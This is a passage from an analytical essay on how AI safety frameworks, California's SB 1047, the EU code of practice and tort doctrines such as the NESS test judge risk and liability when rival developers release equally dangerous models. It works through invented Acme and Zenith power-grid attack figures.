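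The last condition, that a company stay more protective than its competitor, does more to prevent companies from taking turns lowering their standards. Suppose Acme and Zenith both adopt this clause and Zenith's safeguards are weaker. Acme may relax its own until they are only slightly better than Zenith's, but Zenith can't relax further in response because it is already less protective than Acme. A third company with no such policy could still lead both to lower their safeguards to just above its own level. Neither Acme nor Zenith can use the clause if they release equally dangerous models with equal safeguards, because neither then lacks "comparable safeguards".

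Rivals' models can also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions about safeguards. When the company's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors. Here the framework does not require any public acknowledgment or a promise to keep OpenAI's safeguards stronger than the rival's.

These terms may change. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework. On September 1, OpenAI's post about Astra still linked to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the April 2025 version.

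Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further in accepting the marginal argument but requires more disclosure. Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed to keeping the absolute risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It dropped that commitment, arguing that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. Its policy page still listed the version that took effect on July 8 as current on December 2.

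The policy defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the company's own risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic judges that the industry's absolute risk is high and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it must describe how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors', and how that comparison affected its assessment. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision as well as the chief executive.

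Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic does not promise to remain safer than the competitor it compares itself with in this situation. It makes firmer promises about models that could automate AI research. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will match or exceed them. Neither promise applies when a competitor is close behind and lacks strong safety measures, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

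The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was looser. In it, the company said that some protections work for society only if all the relevant organizations adopt them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. The passage did not require the company to confirm what a particular competitor had done, or to stay more protective than that competitor.

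The word "unavoidably" in Anthropic's definition is awkward because Acme can call the risk from Zenith's model unavoidable, and Zenith can say the same about Acme's. Neither company controls the other's model, but together they could avoid both risks. Anthropic accepts this, calling it a collective action problem, and says the best solution is probably for outside bodies to oversee all the relevant developers. The marginal argument may therefore fairly explain why one company goes ahead without giving a government good reason to let both do so.

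### The first release and the second

The this-model baseline also makes a developer's responsibility depend on when it releases its model. If N is the best model available when Acme releases its own, the group's chance of success rises from 4% to 20%, and Acme is responsible for 16 percentage points. When Zenith releases its model a month later, the group already has a better one, so Zenith adds nothing. If Zenith had released first, it would have added 15 points and Acme only one.

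| Order of release (invented figures) | Points added by Acme | Points added by Zenith | Total attributed, out of an actual rise of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acme first | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Zenith first | 1 | 15 | 16 |
| Same day, each compared with the models already out | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| Same day, each compared with a world where the rival releases anyway | 1 | 0 | 1 |

It seems unfair that Acme bears all the responsibility in the first row while Zenith, which built almost the same product, bears none. Supporters can reply that going first matters, because Acme's release raised the public's risk from 4% to 20%. Acme also gets the commercial rewards of being first. Another point in the view's favor is that when models are released one after another, and each is compared with those already out, the amounts assigned to developers always add up to the actual rise in risk.

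This suggests judging each developer as of the moment of release, ignoring later events. Acme then can't defend itself by pointing to a model that Zenith released afterward. That solves the original puzzle when releases are far enough apart, because some developer's model always made the attack easier at the time of its release. It also gives developers some incentive to be careful, since the first to release a dangerous model can't count on a competitor's later release as an excuse.

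The view also gives developers a reason to wait. Zenith could finish its model, hold it until the day after Acme releases its own, and bear no responsibility for any harm. If Acme reasons the same way, both will wait. The delay might be good for safety, but under this view the first company to release would be responsible even though it did nothing worse than the other.

It's also too generous to treat Zenith's later release as adding nothing. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Acme discovers the danger and withdraws its model within a few months. Without Zenith's model, the group would then be back to N and a 4% chance. With it, the group keeps a 19% chance. Zenith's release therefore adds an expected

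0.30 × (19 − 4) = 4.5 percentage points

to the group's chance of success after those few months. This calculation doesn't apply if Acme's model is open-weight, because Acme can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. A careful version of the marginal view would have to include such possibilities, and they make a second release look worse than a simple comparison on release day.

### Releases on the same day, or nearly

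Judging developers at release works less well when the releases are close together. If Acme and Zenith release on the same day, the result depends on what "already exists" means. If it means the models that were out the night before, each company is responsible for a large increase. Those increases add up to 31 points, more than the actual rise, which would be a problem for dividing up damages but not for deciding that both models need safeguards. If it also includes the rival's model, the two companies are together responsible for only one of the 16 points, so the original puzzle returns.

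A supporter of release-day judgment therefore has to use the first comparison and ignore models that are about to appear. This works, but it gives up part of the original argument. If Acme knows that Zenith will release an equivalent at noon, holding back Acme's model that morning prevents only a few hours of extra risk. Someone who holds the strict marginal view should then excuse Acme, even though Zenith could make the same prediction about Acme.

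The same difficulty arises if the releases are a day apart. Zenith's release on Tuesday adds nothing because Acme's came out on Monday, although both companies trained their models over the same months and neither knew which would finish first. A rule could address this by comparing each model with what was available 90 days earlier. Acme and Zenith would then both be measured against N, and neither would gain by waiting a day. But a company that waited 91 days would still escape responsibility, so whether the rule helps depends on how quickly rivals catch up.

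Another possibility is to judge developers when they begin training, which was when the bill first allowed them to claim an exemption. If N was the best model available then, both companies would have to plan for a dangerous model, regardless of who finished first. But training can take months, and criminals may already have downloaded an equivalent model before it ends. Restricting the new model would then prevent very little harm, which was the original objection behind the marginal view.

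## The view that unsafe models should be left out of the comparison

Questions about release dates arise because each developer's model serves as the other's baseline. The no-covered-model baseline avoids them by removing every covered model from the comparison. By that standard, both models are hazardous regardless of which came out first, as the earlier figures for the group attacking a power grid showed.

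Unfortunately, this baseline also removes models that nobody is worried about. Mowshowitz counted this among the bill's two big problems.

### The payroll problem

Suppose a second group, with forty members, does all its own hacking and uses a covered model only to pay people, schedule meetings and sort email. With the model, the group has a 7% chance of blacking out the grid. Without any covered model, some members would quit over late pay, others would miss meetings, and the chance would fall to 2%. (These figures are invented, like the earlier ones.) The chance is 3.5 times as high with the model, so the model has a hazardous capability, and so does every other model that can run a payroll equally well.

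One possible repair is to exclude this kind of help explicitly. Mowshowitz considered a clause under which a general productivity gain would not count unless the model also directly enabled the dangerous act. A model that explains how to build a nuclear bomb would count, but one that handles payroll taxes for the bomb-maker's employer would not. A model that finds flaws in software is harder to classify, because companies routinely use the same skill to protect themselves. Someone would have to draw up and defend a list of generic skills.

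### Mowshowitz's two wordings

Mowshowitz's main proposal was to change the baseline, and he worded it in two ways. One version compares the harm with what people could do "without access to a covered model that itself has hazardous capabilities". The other keeps the bill's phrase about access to a covered model and adds the exception "other than access to other covered models that are known to be safe".

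Both produce the safe-model baseline. Suppose the older model N is safe and can run a payroll as well as the office model can. Without the office model, the forty-member group would switch to N and keep its 7% chance. The office model therefore makes no difference to that chance, and there is no need to decide whether payroll is a generic skill.

For Acme and Zenith, Mowshowitz concluded that if criminals could have done the same thing with either model, with similar difficulty, then both models have hazardous capabilities or neither does. Acme cannot defend itself by pointing to a hazardous rival, because the comparison leaves hazardous rivals out. Meta took the opposite approach in its safety framework of February 2025. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that a model met Meta's "critical" threshold only if a threat scenario would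 not occur without "this particular model". Under a literal reading, neither Acme nor Zenith would meet that threshold, because criminals could have used the other instead, but Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test.

The safe-model baseline is attractive because it describes the world in which every developer obeys the rule. If Acme and Zenith both keep their models from criminals, attackers fall back on N, and the saving is $960 million a year, as in the earlier example of ten groups. The no-covered-model baseline would put the saving at $1.08 billion, but that includes $120 million of damage that would continue with N on the market. On the safe-model baseline, one company's failure to take precautions also doesn't reduce another's legal obligations.

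English courts have reasoned similarly about property that passes from one wrongdoer to the next. Iraq seized aircraft belonging to Kuwait Airways in 1990 and transferred them to Iraqi Airways. One judge found that Kuwait Airways would have suffered its losses even without Iraqi Airways' interference, but the House of Lords held Iraqi Airways liable for six of the planes. According to Mondaq's *Kuwait Airways Corporation*, a note on the later rulings about money, the court measured the loss by comparing the owner's position with the planes and without them. On that measure, the fact that the Iraqi state would have kept the planes anyway doesn't help Iraqi Airways.

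The parallel is limited because a court can judge that seizing somebody's aircraft is wrongful without first asking who else might have seized them. Under Mowshowitz's definition, one must know which other models are safe before judging whether Acme's model is hazardous.

### Both hazardous, or both safe

That makes the definition circular, because the verdict on Acme's model depends on the verdict on Zenith's, and vice versa. The calculation below is not Mowshowitz's, but it applies his rule to the running example. N only doubles the small group's 2% chance, so it counts as safe throughout. The other two models can each be labelled safe or unsafe, which gives four combinations to check against the definition.

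| Labels to check | Acme's 20% against the best safe alternative | Zenith's 19% against the best safe alternative | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hazardous | 20/4 = 5, hazardous | 19/4 = 4.75, hazardous | Yes |
| Both safe | 20/19 = 1.05, safe | 19/20 = 0.95, safe | Yes |
| Acme's hazardous, Zenith's safe | 20/19 = 1.05, safe | 19/4 = 4.75, hazardous | No |
| Acme's safe, Zenith's hazardous | 20/4 = 5, hazardous | 19/20 = 0.95, safe | No |

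If both models are hazardous, each drops out of the other's comparison, so N is the best remaining alternative and both models exceed the threshold. If both are safe, each stays in the other's comparison, so neither adds much. Labeling one hazardous and the other safe leads to a contradiction.

It's like two friends who will each go to a party only if the other does. They could both go or both stay home, and their agreement doesn't settle which. The definition guarantees Acme and Zenith equal treatment, as Mowshowitz wanted, but it doesn't determine whether their models count as safe or hazardous. Acme's lawyers could argue that both models are safe and the Attorney General that both are hazardous, and each side's arithmetic would be correct.

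The no-covered-model baseline avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require anyone to sort the alternatives into safe and unsafe models. California's later statute also avoids it, by excluding every foundation model (roughly, any large general-purpose model) as an alternative source of information.

### What "known to be safe" changes

Mowshowitz's wording allows comparison only with models "known to be safe". At the start, nobody knows whether Acme's or Zenith's model is safe, so neither can appear in the other's comparison. Both developers have to measure their models against N, and by that measure both models are hazardous. Proving that its model is almost identical to Zenith's would help Acme only if somebody had already shown that Zenith's was safe.

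The exception therefore puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a model is safe. The version that only mentions hazardous capabilities could instead put the burden on whoever claims that a model is hazardous, if the state had to prove its case. To show that Acme's model was hazardous, the Attorney General would first have to show that Zenith's was, which would itself require a finding against Acme's.

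A regulator applying the "known to be safe" version could keep a list of safe models. The list starts empty, and a model is added if it makes the attack less than three times as likely to succeed as it would be with the best model already listed, or with no covered model if the list is empty. N is added because it only doubles the 2% chance of success. Acme's and Zenith's models are then compared with N and fail the test, so the list stops growing. This is the shortest list that fits the definition.

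A short list causes a problem in the payroll case, however, because the argument that cleared the office model depended on N being safe. If no other covered model is on the list yet, N raises the forty-member group's chance from 2% to 7%, which is 3.5 times. N therefore fails, and so does every equally good office model after it. If an earlier, less capable model had raised the group's chance only to 4%, it would have joined the list, and N would then have passed at 7/4, or 1.75 times. The fix works if office models improve gradually, which is likely, but a drafter shouldn't rely on it. Mowshowitz's separate clause on general productivity would be a useful backup.

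Much also depends on what counts as knowing. If a developer's own certificate is enough, one careless certificate from Zenith clears Acme as well.

### A safe model combined with an unsafe one

Charles Foster, another participant in the debate over the bill, raised a different kind of case, in which Developer A releases a safe model, Developer B releases an unsafe one, and Developer C cheaply combines the two into something dangerous. Foster argued that the law shouldn't stop A from releasing its model because of what B might do.

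The bill's wording gave some grounds for this worry. In the April print, the "derivative" models for which an original developer could be responsible included combinations of its model with other software. Developers also had to allow for changes that others might make after training, including such combinations. B had trained its model independently, so that model was not a derivative of A's, but the combined product might have been.

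Mowshowitz replied that the safe-model baseline would protect A, because if C could have used a safe model like N for the same supporting tasks, A's model enabled nothing new. Suppose B's model gives the small group a 20% chance of success whether the group combines it with A's model or with N. Then A's model makes success no more likely than N would.

This works only if the comparison treats B's model the same way on both sides. Read literally, the rule compares what A's model can help to do in the real world (20% with B's model) with what criminals could do without any unsafe models (4% with N). That makes A's model hazardous because of B's. To avoid this, one could either keep B's model on both sides and compare 20% with 20%, or leave it out of both and compare A's model alone with N alone. Mowshowitz allowed that the bill might need another clarifying clause for this case, and it probably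 would.

Whether to leave out B's model matters if N is a poor substitute for A's model. Suppose an attack using B's model and N has only a 5% chance of success. A's model makes the attack four times as likely to succeed if B's model is kept on both sides of the comparison, and so counts as hazardous, but it counts as safe if B's model is left out of both. Foster thought A was clearly not at fault, which fits the second result. But if B's model is open-weight and criminals have already downloaded it, restricting A's model may be the only precaution left.

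Some combinations don't include an unsafe model. Williams and colleagues warn that criminals may get more from two models with complementary strengths than from either one, citing a 2024 paper by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt. Suppose two models each give the group a 4% chance of success alone and 20% together, and no other model can replace either. If both are classified as safe, adding either one to the other raises the group's chance fivefold, so both should be hazardous. If both are classified as hazardous, each is left out of the other's comparison and provides only a 4% chance, so both should be safe. Unlike interchangeable models, which must get the same classification, one of these must be safe and the other hazardous, and the definition doesn't determine which. If models are compared only with those already known to be safe, the one tested first will be classified as safe and the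 other as hazardous.

### Escape by small steps

Another weakness of the list of safe models is that a developer can get a dangerous model onto it once a moderately dangerous one is there. Suppose Zenith's model gave the small group a 10% chance instead of 19%. That is only 2.5 times N's 4%, so Zenith's model would count as safe. Acme's 20% is only twice Zenith's 10%, so Acme's model would then count as safe too, although it would be hazardous if Zenith's didn't exist. A single developer could do the same by releasing a weaker version of its own model first.

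Given enough time, this has no limit. Suppose each new model makes the attack 2.9 times as likely to succeed as the last one did.

| Release (invented figures) | Chance of success | Compared with the previous safe model | Compared with no covered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | | |
| First model | 5.8% | 2.9 times | 2.9 times |
| Second model | 16.8% | 2.9 times | 8.4 times |
| Third model | 48.8% | 2.9 times | 24.4 times |

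All three models pass, and the group's chance rises from 2% to almost 50%. A developer whose model raised it straight from 2% to 16.8% would have failed. Requiring developers to prove that their models are safe doesn't help, because they can measure each step honestly and prove what the rule requires.

The marginal view has the same weakness, which Williams and colleagues call the "boiling frog" dynamic. The workshop paper *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this dynamic in any comparison that includes the most dangerous models already available. The safe-model baseline should be less vulnerable because it leaves out the models that regulators have recognized as dangerous, but it does not protect against a dangerous model that has been wrongly judged safe.

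OpenAI's decision to release its gpt-oss models illustrates how such a baseline could move. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that OpenAI judged them against "a moving target", the other models available at the time. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Each release gives the next developer another model to compare its own with, whether or not anyone has tested it carefully. This doesn't show that any of these models was dangerous.

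### A fixed date, a fixed limit, or no increase at all

A fixed-date baseline, like those OpenAI and Anthropic use for some threats, would stop the escape at the second model, where the figure is 8.4 times the original 2%. It would also remove the circularity, but it would bring back the payroll problem, which would get worse each year as criminals came to rely on newer software for their office work.

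An absolute limit would avoid the comparison altogether. If the limit is a 10% chance of success, N and the 5.8% model are below it, and Acme's and Zenith's models are above it regardless of what anyone else has released. But the chance of success depends on the attackers and the grid as well as the model. A team of experts might have a 12% chance without AI, which would put every model over the limit. It makes more sense to base the limit on what the model can do, such as finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in grid software without expert help. However, that limit may stay in place after the skill has become common and restricting models that have it no longer protects anyone.

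European transport regulators use a comparison whose baseline doesn't drift upward. Williams and colleagues describe the principle, known by its French abbreviation GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The small steps in the AI example pass only because the rule allows any increase below threefold. If it allowed no increase, even the 5.8% model would fail when compared with the 2% starting point.

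Such a strict rule can't be the only way to get approval, or no developer could release a more capable model. It can serve as a shortcut for models that resemble an approved one, while more capable models go through full testing. California's bill and the European Union's code of practice both included this kind of shortcut.

### California's limited duty exemption

SB 1047's limited duty exemption included a shortcut for models that would score below a reference model on every relevant benchmark. The reference could be another exempt model, or a model that was too weak for the bill to cover and "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities.

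This rule avoids both problems with Mowshowitz's definition. A chain of models in which each is weaker than the last can't lead to a more dangerous one. Acme and Zenith also can't use the shortcut to clear each other's models, because each model would have to score lower than the other. Whoever claims the first exemption has to justify it another way, and the definition of hazardous capability required a comparison with no covered model at all.

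The shortcut would have been of little use to developers whose models were truly equivalent. Suppose the regulator considers ten benchmarks, and that on each one it is a coin toss whether Zenith's model scores below Acme's. If the results are independent, the chance that Zenith's scores lower on all ten is

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024, or about 0.1%.

Zenith would almost certainly have had to test its own model, even if Acme's was exempt and just as capable.

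Under the bill, a developer that mistakenly claimed an exemption in good faith still counted as complying if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the ordinary requirements. But a developer could not rely on an exemption if it had overlooked a reasonably foreseeable risk. A risk was foreseeable if another developer of a comparably powerful model, or certain government and standards bodies, had identified it by the time of release.

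That provision is well suited to interchangeable models. If Zenith's testers had discovered that their model could attack a power grid, Acme could not have kept its exemption by failing to test for the same ability. The drafters did not limit this to published findings, so Acme might have been held to findings it had no way of knowing about. The bill would also have created confidential forums where developers could share how they managed dangerous models, which might have reduced the problem. Later amendments removed the exemption from the bill.

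### Reference models in the EU's code of practice

The EU's version is in use. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for the most advanced models. A code of practice published on July 10, 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code is voluntary, and its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed.

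The safety and security chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, has a category of "similarly safe or safer" models. A signatory applies it separately to each type of serious risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. It starts by choosing a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions:

- the reference was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office has received the report;
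- the signatory knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards;
- there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model then has to resemble the reference closely. The signatory must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference on any relevant benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error, and must have no known difference that would materially increase the risk. The signatory must also leave a wide enough safety margin for what it doesn't know.

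Unlike California's shortcut, this one is open to equally capable models. But Acme would have trouble using Zenith's model as its reference if Zenith did not share the details. The code presumes that a signatory knows enough about a model only if the model is its own or if it has everything needed for a full assessment, including the model's parameters. The category is therefore most useful within one company's family of models. A talk published by FAR.AI, *The EU Code of Practice*, gives the example of a developer that shows its largest model is safe and applies similar safeguards to a smaller one.

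The first condition is weaker than "known to be safe". A model released before July 10, 2025 can serve as a reference even if it never went through the code's assessment, as long as nobody has good reason to doubt its safety. This gives the list of safe models a starting point, which Mowshowitz's definition lacks, but it presumes that the older models were acceptable.

Some upward drift is also possible, because signatories may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk. If each new model were 2% more dangerous than its reference and then became the next reference, the danger would double after 35 models. As a separate safeguard, the code requires signatories to set measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Signatories may release a model, even one that resembles its reference, only if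 its risks are acceptable by those criteria.

The shortcut reduces the outside scrutiny a signatory faces. The signatory doesn't have to arrange evaluations by independent experts for that risk, or give outside researchers free access to the model for study after release. If the model qualifies for every type of risk, the signatory can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report. A wrong comparison therefore has milder consequences than under Mowshowitz's definition, where a model that passed as safe would have escaped the bill's main duties. If a reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or meet the full requirements.

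The code still makes a comparison when it describes the risk of cyberattacks partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors." It doesn't specify a baseline, so signatories face much the same question of interpretation as California's developers would have.

The code's rule on protecting models against theft even keeps unsafe models in the comparison. Signatories don't have to secure a model if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, whether or not the downloadable model is safe. This is probably because a thief has little to gain from stealing a model when a better one is free. If Acme let anyone download its model, Zenith could stop securing its own slightly weaker one, however dangerous both were.

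## The view that contributing to the harm is enough

The baselines in the last two sections all compare the blackout with an imagined world without some model. A court could instead look at how the blackout actually happened. If the criminals used Zenith's model to write the program that cut the power, Zenith's model contributed to the blackout, even if they could have used Acme's instead.

Victims would find contribution much easier to prove because it depends on what the criminals did, which Zenith's server logs may show. In the earlier example, the victims lost to Zenith because there was a 72% chance that the criminals would have switched to Acme's model and succeeded, and no record can show whether they would have. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, object to relying on such percentages at all. They argue that an average over many cases can't establish what caused a particular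 injury, and that a court needs concrete evidence about the case before it.

Developers would also have better incentives. Under the but-for test, neither company had a reason to be the first to install a safeguard. Suppose ten groups black out grids with Zenith's model, and each blackout costs $600 million. If contributing to the harm is enough, Zenith has to pay the full $6 billion. A safeguard that stops 70% of attackers would leave three blackouts and cut Zenith's bill to $1.8 billion. Of the seven groups it stops, 72%, or about five, would succeed with Acme's model, and Acme would have to pay about $3 billion. That gives Acme a reason to install the safeguard too, and if it stops the same groups there, only the three blackouts that used Zenith's model remain.

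A supporter of the marginal view would object that, on the same figures, Zenith might spend $2 billion on a precaution that prevents only $1.2 billion of damage. Until Acme adopts the same safeguard, Zenith's reduces the total damage only from $6 billion to about $4.8 billion, yet it saves Zenith $4.2 billion. Whether the spending is a waste depends on whether Acme eventually does the same.

### Fires that merge

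American courts developed the idea of contribution largely in cases about railways and fires. In August 1918, according to the plaintiff's evidence, a locomotive started a fire in a Minnesota bog. It smoldered until October 12, then flared up and burned Jacob Anderson's property while huge fires were sweeping the region. The railway argued that it owed nothing if other fires, for which nobody was responsible, would have destroyed the property anyway.

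Lees (1920) rejected that argument for the Minnesota Supreme Court in *Anderson v. Minneapolis, S.P. & S.S.M.R. Co* and upheld the verdict against the railway. The trial judge had told the jurors that if a greater fire swept over the railway's bog fire, the railway was liable only if its fire was still a "material or substantial factor" in the damage. Lees pointed out that if two railways' fires had merged, both companies would have been liable, even though either fire alone would have caused the damage. He thought the railway should still be liable when nobody knew who had started the other fire.

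The decision is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. A Minnesota statute already made railways liable for fires without proof of carelessness, although Lees thought the result would be the same without the statute. He also doubted that the evidence raised the question. Wright and Puppe add that the court never required proof that the railway's fire was big enough to do the damage alone.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court decided a clearer case seven years later. A railway's fire joined another of unknown origin 940 feet north of the plaintiff's property, and either fire alone would have destroyed the property. Owen (1927), in *Kingston v. Chicago & N. W. Ry. Co.*, held the railway liable for the entire loss. He wrote that letting each wrongdoer use the other's wrong as a defense would "permit both wrongdoers to escape and penalize the innocent party".

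That is almost exactly Mowshowitz's complaint about Acme and Zenith. But Owen left the railway two defenses. It might have escaped liability if the other fire had started naturally, for example from lightning, or had been so much larger that it engulfed the railway's fire. The railway had to prove one of these defenses, and it hadn't tried to.

The facts also differ from those in the main version of the puzzle. Both Wisconsin fires reached the property, so they were duplicate causes. If the criminals used only Zenith's model, Acme's is like a fire that nobody lit. Owen's reason for holding the railway liable still seems to apply to Zenith, but his decision doesn't directly cover this situation.

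### Section 27 of the Restatement

The American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes summaries of the common law called Restatements. Courts don't have to follow them but often do. Section 26 of its third Restatement of Torts makes the but-for test the ordinary standard for factual cause, and Section 27 adds a rule for cases like merging fires. If each of several acts alone would have been a factual cause of the harm at the same time, each counts as a cause.

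Suppose the criminals run Zenith's program and Acme's program at the same moment. Each program would be a but-for cause of the blackout if the other were absent, so Section 27 counts both as causes.

Wright and Puppe complain that the section's wording, read literally, would also count pre-empted causes. If the criminals used only Zenith's model but would have caused the blackout at the same time with Acme's had Zenith not released its own, the section seems to make Acme a cause even though nobody opened its model. The official comments avoid this by limiting the section to duplicate causes. Pre-emption then falls under Section 26, where Zenith's release isn't a cause either, because the blackout would have happened without it.

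Section 27 may not come up often. Kohn (2022), in *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes*, reports that few modern cases apply the Minnesota rule, perhaps because investigators now rarely find that two causes were truly simultaneous. Such findings could be even rarer for computer attacks, since logs may show that one program cut the power a few milliseconds before the other.

### The NESS test

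Courts therefore need a test that distinguishes a model that was used from one that was not. Richard Wright proposed one in 1985, building on 1959 work by the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. He called it NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a condition is a cause of a harm if it belongs to a set of conditions that were all actually present and were together enough to produce the harm, and the set would not have been enough without it.

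The condition only has to be necessary for the set to be sufficient, whereas the but-for test requires it to be necessary for the harm itself. When two fires merge and destroy a house, one such set contains dry fuel, oxygen, the standing house and the first fire. Without the first fire, the rest of that set isn't enough to burn the house down, so the first fire is a cause. The second fire doesn't change this because it isn't in that set. It is necessary to a different sufficient set, so it is a cause as well.

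Applied to the case where the criminals used Zenith's model and would otherwise have used Acme's, the test works like this:

1. List the conditions that were present. The criminals wanted a blackout, the grid's software had a flaw, Zenith's model wrote a program that exploited the flaw, the criminals ran it, nobody stopped it, and the power was on.
2. Check that these were together enough for a blackout. They were.
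3. Cross out the program from Zenith's model and leave everything else on the list. The criminals now have nothing to run, so the rest is not enough. Zenith's model passes the test and is a cause.
4. Try to make a similar list for Acme's model. It would have to include a program that Acme's model wrote, and no such program existed. Acme's model is not a cause.

Step 3 only involves crossing an item off the list, so nobody has to ask what the criminals would have done next.

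A condition can guarantee a harm without causing it. Wright and Puppe give the example of a woman who drinks a poison that has no antidote and will certainly kill her within hours, but somebody cuts off her head before it does. The poison didn't cause her death, because the process by which it kills never finished. The same reasoning answers the objection that a shorter list of conditions would be enough in Acme's case, since determined criminals with Acme's model available were bound to cause a blackout sooner or later. Acme's model may have guaranteed a blackout, but the criminals never started the process that would have led from the model to one.

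The same reasoning explains the case where the criminals set off Zenith's program at midnight and Acme's a minute later. Acme's program ran, but by then there was no working power supply, which was one of the conditions it needed.

| What the criminals did | Causes under the but-for test | Causes under NESS |
|---|---|---|
| Used Zenith's model and would have switched to Acme's | Neither | Zenith's model |
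| Ran both programs at once, each enough alone | Neither | Both models |
| Ran Zenith's program first and Acme's when the power was already off | Neither | Zenith's model |
| Needed both models for one attack | Both models | Both models |

NESS also covers causes that are neither necessary nor sufficient on their own. Suppose programs from three developers' models each shut down one power line, and the region goes dark if any two lines fail. The blackout would still happen if any one program were removed, and no program could cause it alone. But each program is a necessary part of a pair that is enough to cause the blackout, so all three models are causes under NESS.

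Wright and Puppe disagree about some unequal contributions. Suppose the region goes dark if it loses 2,000 megawatts, and Zenith's program shuts down 2,000 at the same moment as Acme's shuts down 1,000. Wright would still count Acme's program as a cause, because Zenith's can be described as shutting down "at least 1,000", and Acme's 1,000 is then needed to reach the total. Puppe rejects that description because Zenith's 2,000 was already enough, so for her only Zenith's program is a cause. A court that followed Wright might still excuse Acme if its part was trivial, but that would be a decision about responsibility rather than causation.

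Many legal scholars have accepted the general approach. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, reported that most considered it an improvement on Hart and Honoré, and that no critic had undermined its central idea. Some critics say it is circular, because one has to know which processes cause blackouts before deciding which sets are sufficient. Wright and Puppe disagree, saying that this knowledge comes from the laws of nature. The objection matters little in practice for Zenith, since nobody disputes that running an attack program can cut off the power.

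Wright and Puppe concede that few judges know the test. Most still use phrases such as "substantial factor" or "material contribution" when the but-for test gives the wrong answer, without explaining what those phrases require.

### Payroll software

NESS doesn't solve the problem of breadth that led SB 1047's drafters to include a comparison. If the forty-member group from the payroll example would have broken up over late pay, then getting paid on time counts as a condition for the blackout, and so does the model that ran the payroll. The group's electricity supply and rented office could count too.

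Wright and Puppe would accept this. They want the word "cause" to cover everything that played a part, so that courts decide separately and openly who should be responsible. They also require a causal link between the harm and the *wrongful aspect* of the defendant's conduct. Suppose Zenith was careless because its model had no safeguard against writing attack programs. If the group used Zenith's model only for payroll, this requirement would not be met, because the missing safeguard played no part in the blackout, although the model did.

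This repair works for lawsuits because a court has already identified what the defendant did wrong. It's less useful for classifying a model before release. A regulator deciding whether a model is hazardous can't start from the wrongful aspect of releasing it, because the regulator doesn't yet know whether the release would be wrongful. A statute whose only test was whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe would need some other limit.

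### Harm that would have happened without any wrongdoing

Supporters of NESS can first decide who caused the harm and then consider what would have happened otherwise. Wright (2022), in *Causation (Contribution) and the "No Worse Off" Limitation on Liability*, defends a limit on damages for harm that would have occurred anyway "in the absence of any wrongful conduct by anyone". He thinks courts often apply this limit but mistake it for the but-for test of causation.

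The difference is large for Zenith. In the earlier example of the missing safeguard, correcting only Zenith's carelessness left about an 80% chance that the blackout would have happened anyway. Wright's limit also requires correcting Acme's carelessness, which lowers that chance to 30%. Wright and Puppe say the limit applies when the harm "almost certainly" would have occurred anyway. A 30% chance is far below that, so the limit wouldn't apply and Zenith would have to pay.

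This resembles the safe-model baseline, applied to damages, in that the comparison includes careful rivals but not careless ones. If the criminals would almost certainly have succeeded with an older model whose developer had taken every reasonable precaution, Zenith would have caused the blackout but would owe nothing for it.

English law may reach a similar result. *Blaming the Scots for the common law's factual causation follies* (Wright, 2011) includes an email exchange between Wright and the tort scholar Sandy Steel. Steel wrote that, outside certain exceptional cases, claimants must show that the breach made them worse off or that another tort would otherwise have caused their loss. On this account, Zenith couldn't defend itself by pointing to a rival that would have wronged the victims in the same way.

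American lawyers disagree about whether a wrongdoer should be liable when an innocent cause would have produced the same harm. Kohn imagines a woman with asthma who catches COVID-19 at lunch with two infected coworkers and dies. One coworker knew she was infected and came anyway, while the other did not know. On Wright's view, the coworker who knew would owe no damages if the innocent one would have infected the woman regardless. Kohn worries that this rule would defeat claims despite clear evidence of wrongdoing. The American Law Institute was debating the point in 2022.

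The marginal argument can also return when a court decides whether a company was careless, because courts often judge that partly by how much risk a precaution would have removed. Zenith could say that leaving out its safeguard wasn't careless, because the safeguard would have removed very little risk while Acme's model was available without one. If a court accepted that argument from Zenith and then from Acme, it would find neither company careless, and the victims would lose before anyone discussed causation. A court can avoid this by asking what care every developer in that position should take.

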